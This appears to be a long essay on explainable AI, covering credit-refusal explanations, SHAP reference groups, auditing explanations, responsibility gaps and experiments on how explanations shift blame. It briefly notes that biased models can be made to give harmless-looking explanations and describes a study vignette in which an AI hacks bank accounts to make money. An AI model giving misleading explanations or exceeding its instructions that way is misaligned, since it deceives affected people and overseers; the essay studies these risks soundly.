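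Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, override it and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. An unfaithful explanation would make all of this harder, but a faithful one may not be enough. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, biased models misled clinicians even when the clinicians saw heatmaps. A company that wants to show its overseers can do their job therefore needs to test them, since giving them an explanation is little evidence that they can.

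### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes sample forms with a checklist of common reasons. In a 2023 circular, it told lenders not to rely on the checklist if its reasons don't accurately and specifically identify why they refused someone. By this standard, the invented bank could not blame the applicant's employment history, which its model doesn't use. The law firm Krieg DeVault points out that a lender also can't excuse a failure to comply by saying that its technology is too opaque to understand.

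The CFPB withdrew a 2022 circular on complex algorithms in May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, and WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* reports that it withdrew multiple documents about refusals based on AI. The Act still requires lenders to give reasons, but they now have less official help in deciding what counts as an accurate reason.

An accuracy requirement rules out invented reasons but may leave several true ones to choose from. Both income and debt lowered the refused applicant's score, so a bank that wanted to name just one could defend either. Shanklin and colleagues found that the legal setting doesn't determine every such choice.

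### Opposed interests

Bordt and colleagues argue that this freedom makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable for most situations where the law requires them. They distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone wants the same thing, from adversarial ones. A developer looking for a bug wants the most revealing explanation available, but a bank that has refused a loan may prefer one that the applicant can't use against it.

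People want explanations so that they can trust a decision, contest it or do better next time, and all of these require the explanation to be true. In everyday life, people who explain themselves repeatedly have a reason to be honest, because others will stop trusting them if their explanations prove wrong. But a refused applicant may receive only one explanation and never be able to test it.

Bordt and colleagues add that even an honest explainer has no single true reason to report for an opaque model's decision. The explanation an applicant receives depends on the method, its settings, the exact model and the data used for comparison. In their tests on German credit records with 20 features, every individual had more than 100 possible counterfactuals. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions but could have quite different SHAP values for the same person, even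 when their predictions matched.

The invented bank can change its explanation without changing its model or its method. SHAP compares the applicant with a reference group, and the bank could make a case for any of these three:

| Reference group | SHAP value of income | SHAP value of debt |
|---|---|---|
| All customers | −18.75 | −8.75 |
| Customers who also earn £30,000 | 0 | −10 |
| Customers who also owe £10,000 | −20 | 0 |

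All three rows are correct, so the bank could attribute the whole shortfall to debt, all of it to income, or part of it to each. If low income were more common in a group that discrimination law protects, the bank might prefer to cite debt.

In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) give a similar example with counterfactuals. They compared several methods on one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. One method changed only the entry for a bank account, another changed only the entry for other investments, and a third changed all 14 features, including sex. They suggest that a company might choose among such explanations to avoid blame or other liability, promote its beliefs or increase its profits. Researchers have also made biased models produce explanations that look harmless.

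A bank can therefore mislead people with true statements, but that doesn't make all explanations equally good. Anyone who can run the model can check whether the invented bank would have approved the loan at £45,000. A regulator could also stop the bank from picking a convenient explanation for each applicant by fixing the method, its settings and the reference group in advance. The bank would still choose the model, though, and equally accurate models can need different explanations. Bordt and colleagues show that self-interested explainers have a lot of freedom to choose what explanation they give, but they don't measure how often companies use that freedom.

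The evidence on how organizations use explanations internally fits the cooperative setting better. Most of the data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed compared several methods, which is sensible when trying to understand a model. But a bank's staff who do the same may see conflicting explanations of a refusal and choose which one the applicant sees.

The person giving the explanation may also have little control over the model, as Goethals and colleagues point out. In CK's case, one company calculated the credit assessment and another refused the contract. An employee who deals with customers could pass on a misleading explanation in good faith.

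### Can outsiders audit explanations?

Refused applicants could try to catch a dishonest bank by comparing their letters. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculated how many cases this would take. Their auditor, who could be a regulator or a group of customers, sees the model's decision and explanation for each person in a random sample but has no access to the model.

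They treat a local explanation as a simple rule *g* that is supposed to match the model *f* within some region *R* around the person. For example, the bank might say that it refuses people like the applicant if they owe more than £8,000. The explanation's error is the share of people in the region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision:

$$L(x) = \Pr\bigl[g_x(x') \neq f(x') \,\big|\, x' \in R_x\bigr]$$

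Here *x* is the person who received the explanation and *x′* is someone else in the region. The auditor chooses how much error to tolerate, then tries to estimate what share of all explanations exceed that limit.

To do this, the auditor needs to find several people in the same region. Suppose a customer is in the applicant's region if, on every feature, they are among the half of all customers most similar to the applicant, and suppose the features are independent. With two features, a quarter of customers fall in the region, so a few dozen letters would be enough to start checking. With 20 features, as in the German credit data, the share is ½²⁰, or about one in a million. Even 100,000 customers who pooled their letters would probably not find anyone else in the applicant's region. Real features are correlated, which makes the regions less empty, but counting half of all customers as "similar"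 on a feature is very generous, and a stricter definition would make the regions emptier.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an auditor needs more cases as the regions in which the explanations should hold get smaller, and that auditing is feasible when these regions are reasonably large. They conclude that groups of users can't verify explanations of typical models with many features, even with the help of a campaigning organization. The analysis covers LIME, anchors and gradient methods but not SHAP, which doesn't specify such a region. An explanation that passes the audit can still mislead people in other ways, even if its local rule is accurate.

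An auditor with access to the model can invent similar customers and see what the model decides, instead of waiting for real ones. But Bordt and colleagues argue that such an auditor no longer needs the bank's explanations, because an auditor who suspects discrimination can test the model for it directly, using data and methods that the bank did not choose. They would also advise an examiner who had the source code and training data to test the model directly. Such an examiner could rule out crude manipulation but couldn't show that the bank's explanation was the right one, because several others would be just as defensible.

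This is good advice for a regulator checking whether a model discriminates, but a person who wants to know whether the bank told them the truth still needs someone to compare the explanation with the model. The ruling in CK's case helps because it requires a company that invokes trade secrets to show the disputed information to an authority or a court. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act also let the EU's AI Office demand access to the AI systems it supervises and fine companies that give it misleading information. The Office mainly supervises systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company and systems on very large online platforms, so it would not normally supervise a bank's own credit model.

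### Imperfect explanations as the start of a challenge

People don't have to understand a model fully to contest its decision. If the bank says it refused an applicant partly because of a £10,000 debt that the applicant has already repaid, the explanation has revealed an error that the applicant can ask the bank to correct. The applicant doesn't need to know whether debt lowered the score by 8.75 points or by 20. Even Bordt and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations can, at best, point out some of the factors that contributed to a decision.

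An explanation also commits the bank to a claim that others can check. If the bank says that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000, a court can ask it to run the model with that income. Even a bad explanation can be useful, as CK's case shows. The information that Dun & Bradstreet sent her contradicted the refusal, and without it she would have had much less evidence for her challenge. The Court of Justice said that if the contradiction were established, the agency would have to explain it.

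Seeing several explanations may also help loan applicants, according to research that Goethals and colleagues cite. A bank that has to report all three rows of SHAP values, for instance, can't hide the role of income by choosing a convenient reference group. But applicants may read too much into the explanations, as people did in Xuan and colleagues' experiments, and waste a challenge on something the bank never did.

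A convincing explanation can also discourage people from challenging a decision. Bordt and colleagues warn that explanations may make decisions seem justified or objective when they are not. CK had an obvious contradiction to pursue, a data protection authority that took her side, and courts willing to hear the case. An applicant who receives a plausible but false reason sees no contradiction and may simply accept the refusal. Imperfect explanations are therefore most useful to people who already doubt a decision and can get someone with access to the model to investigate.

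## Arguments that misleading explanations distort responsibility

When an AI-assisted decision harms someone, the explanation that came with it becomes part of the evidence about who was at fault. If a doctor misdiagnoses a patient after looking at an AI's heatmap, people will ask why the doctor didn't use it to spot the mistake. Some philosophers hope explanations will make it easier to identify who is responsible for a harm, while others worry that convincing explanations will lead people to blame the wrong party.

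Someone is responsible for a harm if it would be fair to blame them for it, but is held responsible only if others actually blame, sue or punish them. A misleading explanation can affect both, sometimes in opposite directions.

### Knowledge, control and the responsibility gap

Philosophers commonly think that people are morally responsible for an action only if they knew, or could have known, what they were doing. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who flips a light switch and unforeseeably electrocutes a neighbour. That person is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. But ignorance and loss of control don't always excuse people. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is still to blame for choosing to drink and drive.

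Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that learning machines can create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody meets the usual conditions for blame. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine uses a manual to tell the operator what to expect. The operator is responsible for the results if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. But a machine that learns may behave in ways that neither could have predicted or controlled, so it would be unfair to blame either. One of his examples is a program used to detect lung cancer cells where no senior pathologist is available. Its programmers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. He thinks people can't justly blame them for a false alarm if the program's limits were clear beforehand.

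Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out two conditions for keeping such systems under human control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to people's moral reasons. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system to meet both of these requirements:

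- They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame them for those effects.

The tracing condition requires the same person to understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. Suppose the programmers of an autonomous weapon know its limits but assume that military commanders will take responsibility for using it. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In that case, no one involved meets the condition.

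### How explanations could close the gap

*A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) describes the reasoning behind many calls for explainable AI. If people know why a system produced an output, they can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule it, so they can be held responsible for what happens next. This requires giving the explanation to the person using the system. If a model diagnoses a brain tumour, the physician needs to see which parts of the scan contributed, because the physician can judge whether they are medically relevant and the patient usually can't.

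Robbins nevertheless rejects a general requirement that AI be explainable. He argues that users can evaluate a model's reasons only if they already know which reasons are acceptable, and that programmers could then write those reasons into ordinary software and wouldn't need machine learning. This argument goes too far, because a radiologist can know that a hospital's marking on an X-ray is not a sign of disease without being able to list everything that is.

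Baum and colleagues are more hopeful. In their example, an accredited hiring program recommends that Herbert, a personnel manager, reject April, a Black woman. Herbert doesn't know that the program is biased against Black women. If he follows the recommendation without an explanation, he has no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her, so he isn't responsible for the discrimination. If an explanation shows him that her race and gender counted against her and he rejects her anyway, he can't plead ignorance. Even an explanation that mentions only her university and postcode might make him suspicious enough to compare her with similar candidates.

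Explanations can also help when the manager disagrees with the program. Suppose Herbert ranks April among the three best candidates and the program doesn't. The program might be biased, or its ranking might reflect the fact that people with her qualifications tend to leave quickly for better jobs. Without an explanation, Herbert can't tell which, so his choice will be arbitrary whether he follows the program or not.

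Baum and colleagues doubt that the program's developers or buyers can always be blamed instead. So many people may have contributed that nobody can say who is at fault, and even thorough testing may not reveal how the program will treat an unusual candidate. The program might also be the least biased one anybody could have built. Baum and colleagues therefore want a person to make the final decision, with an explanation available.

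Their argument depends on the explanation being true. They require it to refer to information that actually contributed to the recommendation "and not to confabulations". But they also suggest producing such explanations with a simpler model that approximates the original, as LIME does. Lakkaraju and Bastani showed that such an approximation can leave out a prohibited feature. If Herbert reads that April lacked experience when her race was decisive, he knows no more about the discrimination than he would without an explanation, and has less reason to look for it.

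### Blaming the person nearest the machine

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied several high-profile accidents with automated systems and the media coverage of them. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people wrongly assign responsibility to someone who had little control over the system's behaviour. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, according to EPIC, an organization that promotes ethnography, the nearest human operator takes the blame and the technology's reputation stays intact. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, warn of a similar danger for doctors.

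The person nearest a machine can attract blame even without an explanation. In 2018, an Uber car in self-driving mode killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator was in the car to intervene in an emergency. Baum and colleagues call the operator the most obvious candidate for responsibility, though not the only one. An explanation makes the person nearest the machine look even more blameworthy, because they seem to have had the information needed to catch the error.

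Baum and colleagues' solution could therefore backfire when an explanation is unfaithful. They recommend keeping a person in charge of the decision partly because that person is easy to identify afterwards. Blaming that person may be fair if the explanation is faithful and they can use it. But an unfaithful explanation gives them no fair chance to notice the problem, and they are still just as easy to identify.

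### Blaming the system

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that explanations may lead people to blame the AI system itself. They draw on the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, who sees blame as a response to the reasons behind someone's behaviour. A system that appears to give reasons for its decisions can seem to act on reasons, and so seem a suitable target for blame. Explanations may also make the system's decisions seem intentional, or make it seem more capable, and people tend to put more blame on those they think acted on purpose or could have prevented the harm.

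Blaming software does little for the people it has harmed, since software can't pay compensation or be punished. Blaming the software may also suit the company that made it. Lima and colleagues borrow the term "agency laundering" for using an algorithm to distance oneself from a morally suspect decision. A bank that tells an applicant "the system found your debt too high" draws attention away from the people who chose the data, set the threshold and decided to use the model.

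However, someone who blames a program more may blame its developers just as much as before, or more for having built it. Lima and colleagues inferred the shift mainly from research on how people assign blame in general, so only experiments on explained systems can show whether it happens.

### Blaming the person the decision affects

Explanations can also make people seem to have had control over decisions made about them. If a bank tells a refused applicant to earn £45,000 and later refuses them again, anyone who hears of the second refusal may assume the applicant didn't try hard enough. But the applicant may have had no realistic way to earn that much, and had no say in how the bank weighs income and debt.

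Lima and colleagues think explanations make the people who receive them appear to satisfy the tracing condition. These people don't actually satisfy it, because the condition concerns people who design or use a system and understand what it can do. An applicant who knows what would have reversed one refusal does not have that understanding. Lima and colleagues also point out that under US employment law, people who suspect discrimination have to prove it. Giving them explanations to use as evidence can seem to empower them while leaving those with the least access to a model to find its faults.

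Even a true explanation, such as the advice to earn £45,000, can have this effect. A faithful explanation can also make a system look like an agent with reasons of its own. More faithful explanations would therefore do more to protect users like Herbert than to stop people from blaming the software or the applicant.

### A heatmap on the wrong part of an X-ray

Suppose a developer trains a model to detect pneumonia using chest X-rays from two hospitals. At one, 90% of the patients have pneumonia, and every image has a small hospital marking in the corner. At the other, 10% have pneumonia, and the images have no marking. A model that predicted pneumonia whenever the marking was present would be right 90% of the time at both hospitals. The developer's model also uses the appearance of the lungs, but relies on the marking when the lungs are hard to read.

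A third hospital buys the model. One of its patients, transferred from the hospital that marks its images, has fluid in the lungs from heart failure, which can look like pneumonia. The model reports pneumonia because of the marking. The radiologist agrees, and treatment for the patient's heart starts too late.

The case is invented, but real models have similar faults. The X-ray networks that Oh and Jin discuss relied partly on laterality markers, and CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* describes a model that classified a brain scan correctly by using the eyeball instead of the tumour. Faults like this are common enough in brain imaging that researchers digitally remove features such as eyes and skulls before training.

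What the radiologist could have known depends on what was on the screen:

| On the screen | What the radiologist could know about the model | How the decision looks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | That its reasons are unknown | The radiologist followed unexplained advice |
| Diagnosis and a faithful heatmap, which highlights the marking | That it relied on the marking | The radiologist missed a visible warning |
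| Diagnosis and an unfaithful heatmap, which highlights the lung | Nothing about the marking, with little reason to suspect it | The radiologist checked the model's reasons and agreed |

A radiologist who sees only the diagnosis at least knows that the model might have relied on anything. A faithful heatmap gives the radiologist a chance to discover the fault, which makes it fairer to blame them for missing it, though perhaps not by much. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, heatmaps that highlighted irrelevant parts of the body did little to protect clinicians from biased models. If most trained people would miss a warning, its presence is a weak reason to blame one of them for missing it.

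The unfaithful heatmap makes it harder for the radiologist to discover the fault, but also makes them look better informed. So they deserve less blame for trusting the model, but may well get more. But if the X-ray showed clear signs of heart failure, the radiologist should have noticed them whatever the heatmap highlighted.

In all three situations, the developer could have found the fault by covering the marking and running the model again. If covering the marking changed the diagnosis but covering the highlighted part of the lung didn't, the developer would also have had good evidence that the heatmap was wrong. A radiologist normally can't run these tests.

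An unfaithful heatmap could also mislead the developer, who might see the lungs highlighted and decide that the model needed no more tests. The developer might then expect radiologists to catch any remaining errors with the heatmaps, while the radiologists assume that the developer has already checked the model. Much as with the weapon's programmers and commanders, the heatmap would give each group a reason to leave the checking to the other.

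### Whether tested reliability is enough

Perhaps none of these people needs to understand the model if tests show that it works. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, points out that human minds are opaque too. Irrelevant features can unconsciously influence how scientists classify things, yet it can still be rational to trust those scientists. By this reasoning, a hospital that trusts a radiologist because of a good record could also trust a model with a good record.

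In a later paper, *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) argues that post-hoc explanations have no ethical value if people can check an output in some other way. If a model classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor can order a biopsy. The biopsy gives the doctor control over the diagnosis, and an explanation of the model's reasons adds nothing to that control. Robbins also doesn't think explanations help when nobody can check the output, such as a judgment about who is the best candidate for a job. He compares them to asking an outside committee to guess why a hiring committee chose someone, without talking to its members. When the reasons for a decision matter, he would avoid opaque models.

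The biopsy example works best when the model flags a mole as suspicious. If it wrongly classifies the mole as harmless, the doctor may never order the biopsy. The X-ray case has a similar problem, because further tests might have revealed the heart failure, but a heatmap over the lung made them seem less necessary. Matthias's cancer program was also meant for places with no expert to check its answers.

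Páez objects, however, that a good record only describes past data. The pneumonia model could score 90% at both original hospitals and still fail with transferred patients. This is why Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires a system to respond to the right features across a wide range of circumstances. They give the classifier that recognises wolves by the snow as an example of a system that fails this condition.

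Still, thorough testing could do much to satisfy the tracing condition, which requires someone to understand a system's capabilities and effects but not how it computes each output. A hospital manager who knew that the model was unreliable on marked images could avoid using it on them without knowing anything about its weights. Reliability is less helpful to Herbert because, even if the hiring program is usually fair, he can't tell whether he would be discriminating against April by following it.

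### Responsibility for the explanation itself

Supplying a misleading explanation may make a company responsible for the harm. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer could be responsible for selling a learning machine without properly warning of its dangers in the manual, even if nobody could have predicted the particular accident. Like a manual, an explanation affects what users expect of the system and how carefully they check it.

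Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's discussion of pilots supports this. Pilots should check that an aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do, or have someone else check. If they don't, and later can't avoid a collision, they may be responsible because of that earlier failure. But designers must not make such checks impossible or unduly difficult, and if they do, responsibility can pass to them. A heatmap that falsely shows the model relying on the lung interferes with the kind of check a radiologist should make.

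Baum and colleagues' doubts about blaming developers have less force here, because the developer could easily have foreseen that untested heatmaps would mislead somebody, even though it couldn't have foreseen this patient's misdiagnosis. It may still be hard to say who was at fault if one team wrote the heatmap software, another trained the model and the hospital decided to display the heatmaps. Because no explanation method passes every test, a careful developer might also supply a misleading heatmap in good faith. The developer should at least warn users about the method's known weaknesses. A vague disclaimer would not be enough, and could shift the blame back onto radiologists, who can't tell which heatmaps are wrong.

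This reply identifies who deserves the blame, but they will be blamed only if someone with access to the model discovers that the heatmap misdescribed it. The developer has that access but may also have the most reason to hide the error.

### Answering for a system that nobody understands

People can also be responsible for choosing to use something they don't understand. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to answer for the result. A hospital that knowingly uses an opaque model could accept responsibility in the same way. Lima and colleagues think designers should also accept responsibility, since they profit from their systems and are often best able to compensate the people harmed. Some makers of self-driving cars have promised to take responsibility for accidents.

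This can close some responsibility gaps but not others. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg 2026) distinguishes being the author of an action and liable for it from having a duty of care, and both from having to give good reasons for one's behaviour. A hospital could compensate the patient and justify its decision to buy the model even if nobody deserved blame for the misdiagnosis. April may want more. Baum and colleagues think that someone who has suffered discrimination should be able to hold a person accountable for it, and an apology for buying the wrong software would not admit to discrimination.

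The comparison with a coin also works only if people know what they are relying on. Anyone who tosses a coin knows that the result is random, but a hospital whose screens show convincing heatmaps over the lungs may believe that its model diagnoses pneumonia from the lungs. It may have been careless not to ask how the developer tested the heatmaps, but it did not knowingly accept the risk of relying on a marking. If it had bought the same model without heatmaps, it could much less plausibly have claimed that it thought it knew how the model worked.

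## Experiments on how explanations change blame

A misleading explanation could shift blame to the person using an AI system, the system itself or someone its decision affects. Researchers have tested parts of this argument by asking people whom they blame after an AI contributes to harm. A few have varied whether the AI gave explanations, but none of them varied whether the explanations were faithful.

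### A rejected applicant and an emergency patient

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) tested an idea that Lima and others had put forward a year earlier, that explanations lead people to blame the AI itself. In three studies, 1,153 people read short stories about Taylor. In one story, an AI rejected Taylor for a programming job. In the others, a hospital's AI gave Taylor a low priority in the emergency room, and Taylor either got medication after a long wait or died. Some people read no explanation of the AI's decision. Others read an ordinary explanation, such as a lack of experience, or an openly discriminatory one, such as Taylor being a woman. Everyone then rated how much blame the AI, its developer and the company or hospital using it deserved.

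Across the three studies, ordinary explanations did not change how much people blamed anyone. About 770 people read either an ordinary explanation or none, which is enough to estimate the difference to within about 0.14 standard deviations. A small effect is still possible, but a large one is unlikely. Discriminatory explanations led people to blame the developer more and, to a lesser extent, the company or hospital, but had almost no effect on blame for the AI.

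How much people blamed the AI depended mainly on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine. Those who did blamed the developer slightly more than others did, so there was no sign that blaming the AI reduced blame for the developer.

If the AI had rejected Taylor for being a woman but given lack of experience as the reason, readers would presumably have blamed the developer and the company no more than they did after an ordinary explanation. Few real systems would give a reason as blatant as "because Taylor is a woman", but Lima and colleagues got similar results when some of the stories described race being used to assess a kidney patient, which can be legal.

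These studies provide little evidence about how much people blame the individual who works most directly with an AI. The AI's user was an organization, not a doctor or manager who had looked at an explanation and approved the decision. Participants also didn't rate how much blame Taylor deserved.

### Poisonous mushrooms

*Moral reasoning in a digital age* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments. In the first, 410 people looked at photographs of mushrooms and decided which to pick, with advice from an app. About half saw only the app's classification. The rest also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap and similar images from the training data. All participants then imagined that they had followed the app's advice and given a friend a mushroom that turned out to be poisonous. They rated how much they blamed the AI and themselves on a scale from 1 to 7.

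A follow-up with 501 people tested three kinds of explanation separately:

| Experiment | Explanation | Blame for the AI | Blame for oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 4.15 | 5.34 |
| First | Heatmap and similar images | 3.72 | 5.53 |
| Follow-up | None | 4.72 | 4.61 |
| Follow-up | Heatmap | 4.53 | 4.71 |
| Follow-up | Similar images | 4.62 | 4.95 |
| Follow-up | Highlighted regions with labels | 4.60 | 4.74 |

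In the first experiment, people who saw explanations blamed the AI less. The difference was statistically significant but small, at 0.25 standard deviations. They also blamed themselves more, but that difference could easily be due to chance. In the follow-up, none of the differences between people with and without explanations was statistically significant.

The follow-up is weak evidence against the original finding because each group had only about 125 people, which gave any one comparison at best a 50% chance of detecting an effect of 0.25 standard deviations. As in the first experiment, people who received any of the three kinds of explanation blamed the AI slightly less and themselves slightly more. But the follow-up also changed the story by making the friend a mushroom enthusiast, which may have made people feel less responsible for the poisoning.

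People in the follow-up blamed themselves more if they thought they could have recognised the app's mistake. This fits the worry that an explanation makes users look more blameworthy by seeming to give them a chance to catch the error. But the correlation was only 0.17, and people who already felt guilty might be more inclined to think they should have noticed. Blaming the AI did not correlate with blaming oneself, so people were not generally using the AI as a scapegoat.

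The mushroom that poisoned the friend existed only in the story, so participants saw no explanation for it and had to imagine whether its heatmap would have warned or reassured them. Leichtmann and colleagues also didn't vary how faithful the explanations in the picking task were.

### Responsibility in human–AI teams

Explanations may affect how responsible people feel before anything goes wrong. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to judge, with advice from an AI, whether used cars were worth more than $15,000. About half also saw SHAP explanations, which made the AI seem more transparent. People who found the AI more transparent assigned it more responsibility for the decisions, and people who assigned it more responsibility were more likely to give up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. This seems to conflict with the first mushroom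 experiment, in which explanations reduced blame for the AI, but the two results may be compatible. Matschak and colleagues didn't tell people how they had done, and nobody came to any harm. A user could feel that a transparent AI shares responsibility for a decision and still accept the blame after a friend falls ill.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) studied human–AI teams without varying explanations. In the four studies in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, a two-member team at a bank made a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, and the stories didn't make clear which member was at fault. On a 100-point scale, people assigned a human team member 7 to 14 points more responsibility if the other member was an AI rather than a human, even when they had to imagine being the person they were judging. The effect seems to arise because people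 see AI as less autonomous.

This looks like a mild form of the moral crumple zone, but it may be fair. If software can't be responsible, it is reasonable for a person working with it to carry more of the responsibility than someone working with a human colleague. But people were choosing between the team members, and the bank's managers or the AI's developer might have deserved more blame than either.

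In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) examined whether mentioning an AI's developer in a story changes how people judge who caused the harm. In the story, a user told an AI to make money, and the AI did so by hacking bank accounts. One group also read that the developer had skipped the safety tests that could have revealed the danger. This group gave the user lower ratings for causing the harm than a group that had read only about the user and the AI, but the two groups rated the AI about the same. Carro and Lagnado recruited the groups for separate studies, so differences between the participants may have contributed to the result.

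Describing the AI in more detail also reduced blame for the user. When the story divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, average blame for the user was 28 out of 100, compared with 50 when the AI was a single system. An explanation also adds detail about the AI, so it might draw attention away from the user in the same way, although the story described the AI's parts rather than its reasons for a decision.

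When the user had told the AI to hack the accounts, however, people blamed the user far more than the AI (87 compared with 47). People seem to blame whoever they think made the harmful choice, so an explanation that changes their view of who made it could greatly affect blame.

Even an apparent choice may be enough to make people feel more responsible. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone and chose how to respond to emergencies. People who could select only one action felt less responsible for a crash than those who could select two, four or six. In the final emergency every action led to a crash, so the people with more options couldn't have prevented it either. They may also have been thinking of earlier crashes, some of which they could have prevented. An unfaithful heatmap could similarly make a radiologist feel, or seem to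 others, able to catch an error that the heatmap hid.

### Mock juries

Juries decide who pays for some of these harms, and researchers have asked mock jurors to judge doctors who used AI. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021) gave a representative sample of 2,000 US adults a case in which a patient was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026) repeated the study in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts.

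When the AI had recommended the standard dose of chemotherapy, US participants rated accepting its advice as more reasonable than rejecting it (5.45 versus 4.74 out of 7). German doctors gave similar judgements (6.03 versus 5.31). When the AI had recommended a non-standard dose, accepting and rejecting the advice seemed about equally reasonable. A radiologist who agrees with an AI's wrong diagnosis might therefore be blamed somewhat less for the error. A convincing heatmap could reduce the blame further by making the radiologist look careful, or increase it by making the error look easier to catch.

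Jurors also respond to how a doctor used the AI. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes an experiment in which 282 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, knowing about the AI's warning, and in the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it (AJMC, 2026). The extra reading reduced the radiologist's perceived liability, although the patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions.

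None of these studies varied whether the doctor or the jurors saw an explanation. The closest is an earlier experiment with two groups of more than 650 mock jurors. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that jurors judged radiologists more harshly if an AI had found the problem they missed, but less so if the jurors also learned how often the AI was wrong. This suggests that learning that a heatmap was wrong might also change how people judge the doctor.

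Blaming the AI can also leave the victim worse off. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 mock jurors to divide the fault for harms involving generative AI among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

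One juror had assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When the AI was excluded, the same juror assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. Where the law reduces compensation by the victim's share of the fault, that change would cost the victim $15,000 on a $100,000 loss. In 27% of the cases where the AI had been blamed, jurors gave the victim, the user or both a larger share than they would have received if the remaining shares had been scaled up proportionally. Some of these shifts may be ordinary inconsistency, which can't be measured here because no comparison group divided the fault twice under the same rules.

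Explanations could reduce what victims receive if they made jurors blame the AI more. So far there is little evidence that they do, because ordinary explanations did not increase blame for the AI in Lima and colleagues' studies.

### The missing experiment

To test whether unfaithful explanations misdirect blame, researchers would have to vary only the explanation's faithfulness and keep its plausibility and the harm the same. They could show everyone the same heatmap but change which model it is supposed to describe. The invented case of the radiologist who accepts a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia would work well.

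Participants would read about the case and rate how much blame the radiologist, the hospital, the developer, the AI and the patient each deserved. They would then read what an investigator found by covering parts of the X-ray and running the model again, and rate everyone a second time. The researchers would assign people at random to three groups:

| Group | What people see first | What the investigator finds |
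|---|---|---|
| Faithful heatmap | The diagnosis and a heatmap over the lung | The model relied on the lung |
| Unfaithful heatmap | The diagnosis and the same heatmap | The model relied on the hospital's marking |
| No heatmap | The diagnosis only | The model relied on the hospital's marking |

Before the investigation, the two heatmap groups have identical information, so their ratings should differ only by chance. Comparing them with the group that saw no heatmap would show whether a convincing heatmap shifts blame. The effect of learning that it was unfaithful is

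$$(\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{unfaithful}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{faithful}}$$

Subtracting the change in the faithful group's ratings removes any shift caused by reading a report or answering twice. Nguyen and colleagues could not do this. But people in the unfaithful group learn both that the model relied on a marking and that the heatmap did not show this. The group without a heatmap learns only about the marking, so its final ratings help to separate the effects of the two.

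Suppose average blame for the radiologist starts at 60 out of 100 with the heatmap and 50 without it. After the investigation, it stays at 60 in the faithful group but falls to 45 in the unfaithful group and 40 in the group without a heatmap. The heatmap would have added 10 points of blame at first, and 5 of them would remain even after people learned that it was unfaithful. If blame for the radiologist instead started lower with the heatmap, the interesting question would be whether the heatmap had shifted blame to the developer or the patient.

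The ratings before the investigation matter most in practice, because people rarely find out that a heatmap was wrong. The researchers would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in those ratings as small as the one in the first mushroom experiment.

A version of the mushroom task could test self-blame in the same way. Participants would see the heatmap for the mushroom that poisons their friend before deciding whether to pick it, and would later learn whether the heatmap had shown what the app relied on. Before and after finding out, they could rate how much they blame themselves and whether they think they could have caught the mistake.
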